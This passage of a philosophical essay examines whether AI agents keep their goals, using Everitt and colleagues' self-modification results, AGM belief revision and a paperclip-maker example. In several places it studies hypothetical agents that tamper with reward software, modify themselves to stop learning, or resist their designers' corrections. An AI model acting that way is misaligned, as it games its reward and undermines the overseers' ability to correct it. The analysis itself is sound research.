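Suppose each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, so a constant reward of 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total. Suppose also that the program would earn an average reward of 0.6 per step if it kept trying to win, and 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess. The agents would value the two options, from the next step onwards, as follows.

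| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved the general results behind this pattern. Replacing the goal is an optimal choice for the hedonistic agent, while the ignorant agent is indifferent and might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent changes itself only in ways that leave its behaviour equally good by its original utility function. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but Everitt and colleagues point out that he showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, while their result covers every optimal policy.

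In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal will later fail to pursue it, but by then it no longer has the goal, so it never neglects a goal it has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic adapts one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

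Work by Everitt and colleagues suggests that designers need not settle this dispute. They can try to build an agent that judges the future by its present goal, which would press the button, rather than one that judges each day by that day's goal, which might not. One of the paper's authors accepts in the discussion that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

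### When an agent would change its own goal

Supporters of the finality argument allow for exceptions. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would accept a goal that kept part of its old one rather than be destroyed. Bostrom points out that an agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments so that others would trust it.

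In another of Bostrom's exceptions, an agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes many resources to store and is unlikely ever to make a difference. Suppose the paperclip maker's designers had included a clause about whether clips count when there is no paper left. If the machine became convinced that paper would never run out, it might delete the clause to save memory, and a change of belief would then have led it to alter even the wording of its goal. If the paper did run out, the machine would have to decide whether the useless clips count without its designers' answer.

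Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, adds that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, so an agent that would never choose an action it believed would change its utility function could still choose one that did. Dennis also expects real systems to depart from pure maximisation, for example by taking an action that is good enough when finding the best one would take too long. The finality argument is weaker for such systems. Designers who want to fix a goal's wording would therefore be wise to store it where the agent cannot edit it, rather than rely only on the agent's wish to leave it alone.

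### Goal stores in agent programs

Computer scientists have designed agents that keep their goals separate from what they know. *Goal Change*, by Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, describes such an agent with two relations. *K* picks out the situations the agent thinks it might be in, and *W* picks out the situations in which everything the agent wants is true, "independently of what it knows". The agent's goals are whatever holds in all the wanted situations that it could reach from a situation it thinks possible. New information can rule out situations the agent thought possible, but its wants change only when someone asks it to adopt a goal or withdraws an earlier request.

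This agent keeps a goal even after learning that the goal has become impossible. As Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, point out, its goals then become inconsistent. They avoid the problem by distinguishing the goals an agent has in store from the ones it is currently pursuing. The stored goals form a list in order of priority, and they may conflict with each other or with the agent's knowledge. To choose what to pursue, the agent does the following:

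1. It starts with every future that it considers possible.
2. It takes the highest-priority goal and discards the futures in which that goal fails.
3. It does the same with each lower goal in turn. If a goal would leave no futures at all, the agent skips it, and the goal becomes inactive.

In their example, an agent wants above all to be rich, then to get a PhD, then to be happy. It knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so it skips the PhD and pursues the other two. Then it goes bankrupt and can no longer become rich, so it pursues the PhD and has to skip happiness, which conflicts with it. The agent has stopped pursuing two goals and started pursuing a third, but its stored list of goals and their order haven't changed. Someone who watched only its behaviour might think it no longer valued happiness.

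The agent removes a goal from the list only by explicitly dropping it. It can therefore respond to everything it knows without losing any of its goals, which is roughly what a defender of separation wants.

However, both frameworks leave out the kind of learning that causes trouble for goals, where the agent has to choose which beliefs to give up. They model knowledge, which is always true, so new information only rules out possibilities. The designer's axioms also specify which actions make the agent rich, and the agent cannot revise those axioms.

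Suppose it could. After its bankruptcy, the agent might come to believe that being rich really consists in having many friends. If it thought it could have many friends and be happy, but not if it also pursued a PhD, it would drop the PhD and start pursuing friends and happiness, even though its stored list still contained the same three goals.

### The same wording with a different application

Totschnig objects that an agent's understanding of its goal shifts as it learns. This objection applies to any separate store for the goal, because the agent can only apply *U* to outcomes as it understands them. A designer could give a self-driving car the goal of knocking over stop signs without changing its model of the roads, but Totschnig attributes this apparent separation to the car's limited model, which covers only traffic and does not change while the car is operating.

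Physicists in the 1880s believed that light travelled as waves through the aether, a medium filling space. Suppose they had given a machine the goal of keeping the aether near the Earth as still as possible. Once the machine learns that there is no aether, it can read the goal in two ways. If it reads the goal as the physicists understood it, the goal is impossible. Every outcome then has the same value, so every action has the same expected utility and the goal no longer guides the machine. If the machine instead considers what the physicists would have wanted had they known better, it might conclude that they cared about clear astronomical observations, and start removing dust from the atmosphere. Totschnig compares this choice to the long debate about how to interpret a political constitution. Neither reading changes the stored sentence, but neither leads to what the physicists had in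 mind.

Defenders of the finality argument hope that designers can keep some control by wording a goal wisely, even if the goal stays the same only in name. Totschnig quotes Bostrom's hope that an AI could keep an essentially unchanging final value while coming to understand it better, perhaps very differently from its programmers but not in a random or hostile way. Bostrom says that how to achieve this is an open question. Totschnig considers the hope misplaced, pointing out that humans alone have produced a great variety of worldviews and that a superhuman AI's might be stranger than any of them. Totschnig concludes that an agent that reinterprets its goal is, for practical purposes, deciding for itself what the goal will be.

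This conclusion is too strong. People can influence something without predicting it in detail. The drafters of a constitution cannot foresee every judgment courts will base on it, but it still matters whether the text guarantees trial by jury. Similarly, a machine told to make paperclips seems more likely to end up making something like paperclips than a machine told to protect coral reefs. Dennis also questions whether a superintelligence would have to rethink its concepts. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a mind so intelligent yet so rigid about what a paperclip is, but does not take this as proof that no such mind could exist.

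Still, the stored wording limits what the agent will do only if the agent is reluctant to revise its bridge beliefs, the ones that connect words like "paperclip" to things in the world. An agent that revised them freely could attach the stored words to almost anything. The defenders' answer depends on this reluctance, but separation does not provide it, because the bridge beliefs are outside the store, where learning can change them.

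### Choosing between two readings

We might also expect an agent that wants to preserve its present goal to preserve its present reading of that goal. Suppose the paperclip maker is deciding whether a clip has to be usable, and its decision will lead to one of the two outcomes compared earlier: a billion clips and no paper, or a million clips in use. The number of paperclips that results depends on whether whoever is counting includes unusable clips.

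| The machine's decision | Paperclips, if shape is enough | Paperclips, if they have to be usable |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is enough | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Clips have to be usable | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each reading of the goal implies that the machine should adopt that reading. If the machine has already settled on one, its aim of preserving its goal gives it a reason to keep that reading. The aim can't help it choose a reading when it has none, because it would need one to work out which choice served its goal better.

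Even a machine that has settled on one reading of its goal may not realise that there is anything to protect. In the model used by Everitt and colleagues, an agent changes its utility function by choosing an action that changes it, and their theorem is about which of these actions it would choose. Revising a belief is not such an action, so the theorem does not rule out the machine coming to believe that useless clips are not paperclips.

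The machine could also assign a probability to each reading and maximise the expected number of paperclips, as it did when it compared a million useless clips with 300,000 in use. If it has to choose between a billion useless clips and a million in use, it will make the billion whenever *p*, its probability that shape is enough, is above 0.001. Even a machine that was 99.8 per cent sure that useless clips do not count would make them, because their expected value would be two million. A small change in its beliefs that raised *p* from 0.0005 to 0.002 would reverse its plan.

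### Where to keep the bridge beliefs

In this calculation, *U* is the number of paperclips, and the machine's uncertainty about what counts as one belongs to *P*. Such a machine would welcome information about what a paperclip is, because, as Bostrom notes, information never has negative value in standard formal models. If *p* is 0.5, for example, making the billion clips immediately has an expected value of 500 million. If the machine could first find out which reading is right, it would have an even chance of making a billion or a million clips that count, for an expected value of 500.5 million. It would willingly read a letter from its designers about what they meant, but it might be just as willing to learn from a less reliable source.

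A designer could instead put the reading into *U*, for instance by giving value to any piece of bent steel of a certain shape, whether or not it can hold paper. The machine would then regard a proposal to count only usable clips as a change of goal, and would resist it even if it came from the machine's designers. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with designing an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns. A realistic agent would want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current utility function. Freezing the reading also wouldn't remove every bridge belief. The machine would still have to decide what counts as steel, and a more technical definition would contain other terms that the machine had to apply.

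Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by defining utility over the history of the agent's actions and inputs. The same history always receives the same score, whatever the agent believes about the world behind it. The separation protects the goal at all three levels, but the goal is no longer about paperclips. If the machine scores camera images of full warehouses, a good photograph of a full warehouse will score as well as a real one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out a chess program tampering with the board software to receive high rewards without winning. A utility function that also depends on the agent's actions can help prevent this, but its designers have to identify in advance which actions would be tampering.

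Storing a goal about the outside world separately from the agent's beliefs reliably protects only the goal's wording, and only if the agent cannot edit the stored goal. With that wording fixed, an agent whose goal is to maximize paperclips always prefers more paperclips to fewer. But whether it prefers a billion useless clips to a million clips in offices depends on what it counts as a paperclip, which its beliefs still determine. Protecting how the goal is applied would therefore mean restricting how the agent revises those beliefs.

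## Marking the goal as unrevisable in a formal theory of belief change

If storing a goal apart from the agent's beliefs does not protect how the goal is applied, designers could instead write the goal as a sentence among those beliefs and control which sentences the agent may give up. This requires the agent to act on such sentences. For example, if the paperclip maker believes that an object is to be made, it makes that object.

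Logicians have studied controls of this kind in detail. Their standard theory of belief change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms, although people who later applied it to norms had to modify it a good deal.

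### The AGM theory

AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set *K* that contains all of its own logical consequences, Cn(*K*), so *K* = Cn(*K*). No real agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has noticed.

A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, written *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
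- Contraction, written *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p*, along with enough other sentences that *p* no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, written *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever it has to in order to stay consistent.

An agent that learns something surprising needs revision. AGM builds this out of the other two operations, using a rule called the Levi identity:

*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*,

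where ¬*p* means "not *p*". Suppose the paperclip maker believes that a crate is full of wire, opens it, and finds it empty. It first gives up the belief that the crate is full, which leaves it with no opinion, and then adds the belief that the crate is empty. If it had inferred that the crate was full from a delivery note and a belief that the notes are reliable, it also has to give up one of those.

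AGM leaves open which one. It gives conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should meet, rather than a single recipe. Six of the postulates are basic.

| Postulate | What it requires of *K* \* *p* |
|---|---|
| Closure | It contains all its own logical consequences. |
| Success | It contains *p*. |
| Inclusion | It contains nothing that does not follow from *K* and *p* together. |
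| Vacuity | If *p* is compatible with *K*, it is simply *K* + *p*. |
| Consistency | It is consistent, unless *p* contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | It is the same for any two logically equivalent inputs. |

Two supplementary postulates deal with inputs of the form "*p* and *q*". Contraction has its own postulates, including another called Success, which requires that the agent no longer believe *p* after contracting by *p*, unless *p* is a logical truth.

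### Why the standard theory rules out insulation

Let *g* be the sentence that states the goal, such as "paperclips are to be made". Its negation, ¬*g*, is logically consistent. If the agent revises by ¬*g*, the new belief set must contain ¬*g* (by Success) and therefore cannot contain *g* (by Consistency). So in AGM every goal that is not a logical truth has at least one input that removes it.

Designers might hope to avoid this by making the agent extremely reluctant to give up *g*. Gärdenfors introduced an ordering of beliefs, called epistemic entrenchment, that can represent this reluctance. The more entrenched a belief is, the more valuable it is in inquiry and the less readily the agent gives it up. A law of nature, for example, is usually more entrenched than a report of a single fact. An agent contracting by *p* keeps another belief *q* if *p* is less entrenched than "*p* or *q*".

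Gärdenfors's Maximality postulate prevents designers from putting *g* at the very top of this ordering, because it allows only logical truths there. If designers simply dropped Maximality and put *g* at the top, an agent asked to give up *g* would give up all its beliefs, including the laws of logic. This is because it would keep a belief *q* only if "*g* or *q*" were more entrenched than *g*, and nothing would be.

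Designers can, however, make *g* and its consequences more entrenched than everything except the logical truths. Then only an input that by itself contradicts *g* can remove it. To accept an input *p*, the agent contracts by ¬*p*, and it keeps *g* if ¬*p* is less entrenched than "¬*p* or *g*". This disjunction follows from *g*, so it is at least as entrenched as *g*. If *p* is consistent with *g*, then ¬*p* does not follow from *g*, so ¬*p* is less entrenched than *g*.

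This protection is guaranteed for only one revision, because learning can change the ordering. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, criticise AGM for leaving the strength of beliefs out of the belief set, so the theory doesn't connect the agent's ordering before a revision with its ordering afterwards. In their example, an agent believes both *p* and *q*, and is surer of *q*. If it learned that the two can't both be true, it would keep *q*. But if someone first confirmed *p*, the agent might become surer of *p* than of *q*, and would then give up *q* when it learned of the conflict.

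The paperclip maker could lose its goal this way. Suppose it believes *g* and, less firmly, that all the steel is to go to a bridge. A second message confirms the bridge order. When it then learns there is too little steel for both, it may drop *g*, although neither message contradicted *g* by itself.

Without a suitable ordering, a goal is even less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that satisfies the AGM postulates for revision but keeps only the input and its consequences whenever an input contradicts its beliefs. Such an agent could lose its goal by learning that a crate it thought held wire was empty.

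### Operations that protect a sentence

The Success postulates are controversial even among logicians with no interest in goals. People have beliefs that nothing could make them give up, and most of us would refuse to believe certain claims no matter who made them. Logicians have therefore developed "non-prioritised" operations, in which new information is not always accepted.

In 1997 Makinson proposed screened revision, in which the agent has a set of core beliefs. The agent ignores any input that is inconsistent with the core. It accepts any other input, but may not remove a core belief to keep its beliefs consistent. If *g* is in the core, the agent keeps *g* whatever it learns. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a similar idea informally as the hard core of a scientific research programme.

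Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues later studied credibility-limited revision, in which designers specify which inputs the agent will accept rather than which beliefs it must keep. Eduardo Fermé and Hansson applied the same approach to removing beliefs and called this shielded contraction.

| Operation | What the designers specify | What the agent does | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened revision | A set of core beliefs | Ignores inputs that contradict the core, and keeps the core when it accepts others | Success for revision |
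| Credibility-limited revision | A set of credible sentences | Revises by credible sentences and ignores all others | Success for revision |
| Shielded contraction | A set of retractable sentences | Removes retractable sentences on request and refuses to remove others | Success for contraction |

Protecting *g* takes more than refusing requests to remove *g* itself. Suppose someone asks the paperclip maker to stop believing that a certain object is to be made. This belief is retractable, so the machine carries out an ordinary contraction. But the belief follows from *g* together with the belief that the object is a paperclip, so the machine must give up one of these, and it might give up *g*. *Levi and Harper identities for non-prioritized belief base change* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) gives a condition that prevents this. When the agent removes a retractable sentence, every irretractable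 sentence must still follow from what is left.

Shielding also requires a change to the Levi identity. If the machine revised by ¬*g* in the usual way, it would fail to remove *g* and then add ¬*g* anyway. It would believe a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic. In the modified version that Garapa and colleagues use, the agent adds an input only if it can remove the input's negation, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged.

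An agent can also lose a protected belief by hearing an explanation. Garapa and colleagues imagine John, who goes on a retreat in December 2019 and hears no news until June 2020. When he returns, we tell him that the streets of some of the world's main cities were empty for weeks, and he doesn't believe us. We then tell him that a virus had appeared and much of the population had to stay home. He remembers hearing about the virus before he left, and now believes the whole story, including the empty streets.

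Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, defend this way of responding to new information. Their example is the claim that someone's five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today, which becomes believable once we learn that the king visited a local school. The approach is sensible for surprising news, but it does not insulate a goal from revision. A paperclip maker that reasoned this way would ignore the statement that paperclips should not be made if it heard only that, but might accept it together with the news that every office in the world has stopped using paper.

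Designers can prevent this by requiring that every consequence of a credible sentence also be credible. If ¬*g* is not credible, then no explanation that implies it is credible either, and the machine will reject any such explanation, however good the evidence for it. When only part of a message threatens the goal, selective revision lets the machine accept a weaker version instead of rejecting the whole message. For example, it could believe that the offices have stopped using paper and ignore the conclusion about paperclips. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends this idea from new information about an unchanged world to news that the world has changed.

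Booth and Varzinczak also consider keeping Success and giving up Consistency. Information that does not cohere with the agent's beliefs then puts the agent into a "maintenance mode", in which it needs clarification or some other repair. Designers could use this as an alarm. A machine that received a message contradicting its goal would stop making anything until the designers had resolved the conflict. The repair might change the goal, so the goal would not be insulated, but the machine could not change it unnoticed.

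Friedman and Halpern question whether Success addresses the right problem. If the agent has already decided to accept an input, it will believe that input afterwards. The difficult part is deciding whether to accept it, which AGM doesn't describe. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her belief after one trial, though she might after several. If the paperclip maker never accepts ¬*g*, its revisions can satisfy every AGM postulate without ever removing *g* in response to ¬*g*, but its designers would still have to justify its refusal to accept ¬*g*.

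Bayesian agents can have protected beliefs without any special operation. If an agent gives *g* a probability of 1, then for any evidence *E* with a probability above zero,

*P*(*g* | *E*) = *P*(*g* and *E*) / *P*(*E*) = *P*(*E*) / *P*(*E*) = 1.

Nothing the agent learns by this rule can make it less certain of *g*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a defect of models that identify full belief with probability 1, since people do give up beliefs they were sure of. Likewise, an agent that becomes certain of a false report can never use the rule to correct that mistake.

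### A paperclip that cannot hold paper

Even if an operation protects the goal perfectly, the agent still has to work out what the goal requires. A small example with a belief base shows how much this depends on the agent's other beliefs. A belief base is a finite list of the beliefs that the agent holds in their own right. The agent also believes whatever follows from the list, but gives up a derived belief when the list no longer supports it.

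Suppose the paperclip maker is considering one of Petersen's clips 20 nanometres long. It has not yet asked itself whether something so small could hold paper. Let *C* mean that the object is a paperclip, *M* that it is to be made, and *H* that it can hold sheets of paper together. The machine's belief base contains four sentences:

- *W*: the object has the clip shape.
- *b*₁: if *W*, then *C*.
- *b*₂: if *C*, then *H*.
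- *g*: if *C*, then *M*.

It infers from these that the object is a paperclip, that it can hold paper and that it is to be made. It then learns ¬*H*, that the object can't hold paper.

To accept this, the machine must first stop believing *H*, which follows from *W*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ together but not from any two of them. Giving up any one of the three is therefore enough. The base thus has three remainders, the logicians' term for maximal subsets that do not imply *H*. All three contain *g*, because *g* was not used to infer *H*. After adding ¬*H*, the machine reaches one of the following conclusions.

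| Belief given up | What the machine concludes about the object | Does *M* still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | It is not a paperclip, and does not have the clip shape after all | No |
| *b*₁ | It has the clip shape but is not a paperclip | No |
| *b*₂ | It is a paperclip that cannot hold paper | Yes |

The machine would not have given up the goal in any case, so protecting it would have made no difference. But the machine will make the tiny clip in only one of the three cases. If it gives up *b*₁, it will not make the clip, even though it still believes exactly the sentence its designers gave it.

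AGM allows for ties between remainders. The agent uses a selection function to pick the best remainders and keeps only the beliefs they share. If the machine considers giving up *b*₁ and giving up *b*₂ equally good, and both better than giving up *W*, it will give up both and keep *W* and *g*. It will then know the object's shape and its own goal, but have no opinion on whether to make the object.

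The goal *g* was safe partly because the machine stored its beliefs as a belief base, which is a list of sentences without all their logical consequences. A full belief set containing *H* would also contain "if *g*, then *H*", which follows trivially from *H*. The machine could then stop believing *H* but keep that conditional by giving up *g*. In a belief base, a merely derived sentence is not kept for its own sake, so the machine would not give up its goal to keep one.

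Another proposal restricts each revision to the beliefs relevant to the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that splits a belief set into parts with no basic sentences in common, and changes only the parts that share a basic sentence with the input. In this example, the closed belief set contains exactly what follows from *W*, *C*, *M* and *H*, so each of these sentences gets its own part. When the machine learns ¬*H*, it keeps *C* and *M*, and makes the tiny clip. That might be what its designers want. But if it had instead learned that the object was not a paperclip, it would also have kept *M*, and would have made the object even though its reason for making it was gone. With the belief base, it would have dropped *M* when it lost *C*.

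Logic does not determine whether the machine should give up *b*₁ or *b*₂. Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that no theory can settle such choices if it considers only an agent's beliefs and the logical relations between them. It must also consider the arguments on which the agent bases those beliefs. If the machine believes *b*₂ only because every paperclip it has examined could hold paper, the tiny clip is a natural exception and *b*₂ should go. But if its designers told it that paperclips are by definition for holding paper, and it inferred *b*₁ from seeing many clips of the usual size, then *b*₁ should go, even though the four sentences are the same in both cases.

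Someone could reply that the entrenchment ordering records the results of such arguments, so that *b*₁ is more entrenched in one case and *b*₂ in the other. Pollock and Gillies would not be satisfied, since they think virtually all the AGM postulates are false when interpreted in terms of reasons for belief. Their objection matters here even if AGM can be defended against it, because designers who want the machine to apply its goal correctly have to give it good reasons for its bridge beliefs, and marking *g* as unrevisable does not supply any.

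### When the evidence contradicts what the goal requires

Suppose the machine has its original four beliefs and hasn't yet learned that the clip can't hold paper. A designer looks at the object and says that it is not to be made. The machine accepts this, so it has learned ¬*M*. Since *M* followed from *W*, *b*₁ and *g* together, the machine now has to give up one of these three, possibly *g*, but it can keep *b*₂.

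If the machine may give up *g*, it can conclude that the object is a paperclip that nobody should make and that its instructions were too broad. If *g* is protected, it has to give up *W* or *b*₁, and either way it concludes that the object is not a paperclip. If the instructions really were too broad, this conclusion is false, and protecting *g* has moved the error from the goal into the machine's beliefs about the world.

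If the machine gives up *b*₁, protecting the goal can also cause the reinterpretation it was supposed to prevent. In the example, *b*₁ concerns a single object, but a real machine would probably hold a general belief that anything with this shape is a paperclip. If it gave up that belief, it might stop counting ordinary clips as paperclips too. The protected machine would then keep the wording of its goal but apply it differently, whereas an unprotected machine could have changed the wording, where its designers could see the change.

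Pollock and Gillies' way of measuring support shows how this might happen. An argument is as strong as its weakest link, and the agent must give up a belief if the argument against it is at least as strong as the argument for it. Suppose the machine's camera supports *W* to degree 0.95, and its experience with clips supports *b*₁ to degree 0.8. It trusts the designer's remark to degree 0.9. Its support for *g*, an old instruction that it might have misread, has a strength of only 0.6.

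The argument against each belief uses the designer's remark and the other two beliefs. For example, the argument against *b*₁ is that paperclips are to be made, but the object has the clip shape and is not to be made, so having the shape is not enough to be a paperclip. Protecting *g* amounts to raising its support from 0.6 to 1.

| Belief | Support for it | Argument against it, if *g* has support 0.6 | Argument against it, if *g* has support 1 |
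|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *b*₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *g* | 0.6 or 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without protection, the machine gives up *g*, the belief with the least support. Protecting *g* makes it give up *b*₁ instead, even though its evidence for both beliefs is unchanged.

A Bayesian machine that is certain of *g* behaves similarly. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that the object is a paperclip, and then becomes certain that the object is not to be made. Its certainty about *g* rules out a paperclip that is not to be made, so the probability that the object is a paperclip falls to zero, however strong the earlier evidence was.

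Designers could respond by protecting *b*₁ as well. The machine would then have to give up *W*, denying that the object has the shape it plainly sees. If they protected *W* too, the designer's remark would contradict the core, and a machine using screened revision would ignore it. Garapa and colleagues give an engineering example in which this is the right response. If a sensor's readings violate constraints based on reliable past data, the system can treat the sensor as faulty and disregard it. With *g*, *b*₁ and *W* all in the core, the paperclip maker would likewise treat its designer as unreliable.

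The machine's inference could be right, since the designer might have meant that tiny clips are not really paperclips. In that case, the machine should give up *b*₁. Friedman and Halpern's distinction between what a sensor reports and how the world is would help here. The machine could record only that the designer said the object was not to be made, and then ask why. But if it has to accept ¬*M* before getting an answer, the goal's protection determines what it gives up.

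### Goals that influence beliefs

In these examples the goal affects what the machine believes about the world. This need not be irrational. *The role of goals in belief selection* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2009) argues that an agent may use its goals to choose between revisions when it has no other reason to prefer one.

Their example is a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal policy will reduce unemployment, that more government spending would also reduce it, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. Someone he trusts then convinces him that a liberal policy won't get him re-elected. He has to give up either his belief that the policy will reduce unemployment or his belief that lower unemployment will get him re-elected, and the evidence doesn't favour one over the other.

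Boella and colleagues advise him to keep the belief about elections. If it is true, he can still win by spending more, whereas if he gave it up he would do nothing and lose. If it is false, he will lose whichever belief he keeps. So keeping it can only help him, as long as he doesn't mind the risk of wasting the money.

They contrast this with wishful thinking, in which an agent believes something because it would like it to be true. Suppose the politician is attached to liberal economics and would love the policy to reduce unemployment. That is no reason to believe that it does, because believing it does not make it any truer. To avoid wishful thinking, he should ask how well each belief would serve him if it were true and if it were false.

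This reasoning assumes that what the agent believes has no effect on which alternative is true. Boella and colleagues illustrate the danger of this assumption with a well-known fallacy about nuclear war. According to the fallacy, we should disarm because weapons are a waste of money if there won't be a war, and if there will be one, we will die with or without them. This ignores the possibility that disarming affects whether there is a war. An earlier paper, *Choosing Your Beliefs* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2007), adds that the agent should not have information making one alternative much more likely than the other.

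Protecting a goal violates this last condition. The politician's goal affects only the choice between equally well supported beliefs, but the paperclip maker's protected goal made it give up *b*₁ in favour of *g*, which had less support. It concluded that the object was not a paperclip mainly because its goal would otherwise have been mistaken. This resembles wishful thinking, although the machine need not want anything to be true about the object. It adjusts its other beliefs to fit a premise that its designers have not allowed it to question.

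Bridge beliefs also make the test for wishful thinking harder to apply. The politician will find out on election day whether he has won, whatever he believes about unemployment. The paperclip maker has no such independent check, because its count depends on its bridge beliefs, as it did with the billion useless clips. If it chose those beliefs to get the highest count, it would give up *b*₂ and count the tiny clips, since it could make far more of them from the same wire. It can apply the test properly only if it accepts that it could be wrong about what counts as a paperclip.

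Suppose, finally, that the designers keep correcting the machine, and that it always accepts what they say about particular objects. They tell it not to make tiny clips, then rusty ones, then any clips on Sundays. Each time, it protects *g* by concluding that those objects are not paperclips. It obeys every correction, but "paperclip" gradually comes to mean little more than "thing the designers want made". The designers might be content with this, but the machine could never tell them that their original instruction was too broad, because it would always have concluded that the exceptions were not paperclips.

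## Protecting a goal as scientists protect the core of a theory

Scientists have often kept a law despite observations that contradicted it, blamed some other assumption, and turned out to be right. A machine does something similar when it protects its goal by deciding that any inconvenient object is not really a paperclip, although this may seem like cheating. The scientists still considered the law revisable, and they sometimes gave it up later. If designers could protect a goal as scientists protect a law, they might avoid some of the drawbacks of the formal operations that shield a sentence permanently.

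### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos (1968) argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that scientists work on research programmes, which are series of theories that share a hard core. The core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, including hypotheses about how many planets there are, how heavy they are and how telescopes work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out, Newton's laws alone don't imply anything about what we will see in the night sky. Astronomers need the belt to derive a prediction, and if the prediction fails, they can blame the belt instead of the core.

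In Lakatos's terms, a programme's negative heuristic is the rule against blaming its core. A programme also has a positive heuristic, a set of hints about how to change the belt. If a planet strays from its expected path, for example, one hint in Newton's programme is to look for another body pulling on it.

In an example from his lectures, Lakatos imagined an astronomer who explains a planet's odd path by proposing a small unknown planet nearby. Nobody can see it, so the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so the astronomer questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. The astronomer never considers Newton's laws refuted. This is more than stubbornness, because each new suggestion is a further claim about the world that people can check. Lakatos thought that if one of them succeeded, we would call it an outstanding piece of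 science.

He therefore judged a programme by how its belt changes. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something its predecessor didn't, and at least some of these predictions turn out to be true. Otherwise it is degenerating. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos contrasted his view with Poincaré's. Poincaré thought that scientists could keep such principles by convention indefinitely, while Lakatos thought that they may have to abandon the core if the programme stops predicting new facts. The core is "irrefutable" only because scientists have decided to treat it that way, and they need continuing success to justify that decision.

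### Uranus, Mercury and the neutrino

The cases of Uranus and Mercury show how this standard works. In the 1820s, the astronomer Friedrich Bessel suggested that the odd orbit of Uranus might mean that gravity departs from Newton's inverse-square law. Experiments had ruled this out by the 1840s, according to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014). Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the law and independently calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to the predicted position.

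Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* recounts that Le Verrier had trouble with Mercury before this success. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around its orbit, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds per century of this movement unexplained, a discrepancy that takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Others tried adjusting the inverse-square law in the 1890s, and Einstein later explained the movement with general relativity.

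Lahav and Massimi compare these cases with one from nuclear physics. In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron, and the process seemed to violate the law that angular momentum is conserved. Some physicists considered giving up the law, but Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle instead.

| Problem | Change to the belt | Change to the core | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | A new planet, Neptune | A different law of gravity | Astronomers found Neptune |
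| Orbit of Mercury | A new planet, Vulcan | A different theory of gravity | General relativity replaced Newton's theory |
| Beta decay | A new particle, the neutrino | No conservation of angular momentum | Physicists detected the neutrino in 1956 |

The policy that led Le Verrier to Neptune failed when he used it again to propose Vulcan. Physicists waited more than twenty years for direct evidence of the neutrino. Anyone who protects a claim this way has to accept that they will sometimes be wrong for a long time.

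Astronomers also kept the core of Newton's theory for decades after the search for Vulcan failed. Lakatos thought they were right to, because he held that scientists should not eliminate a theory before they have a better one. Einstein's theory explained what Newton's had, accounted for Mercury's orbit, and correctly predicted that the Sun would bend starlight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Lakatos always required a rival theory, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without a replacement. It also stresses that a degenerating programme can recover, so there may be no definite moment at which scientists have to abandon its core.

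### Reinterpretation within a research programme

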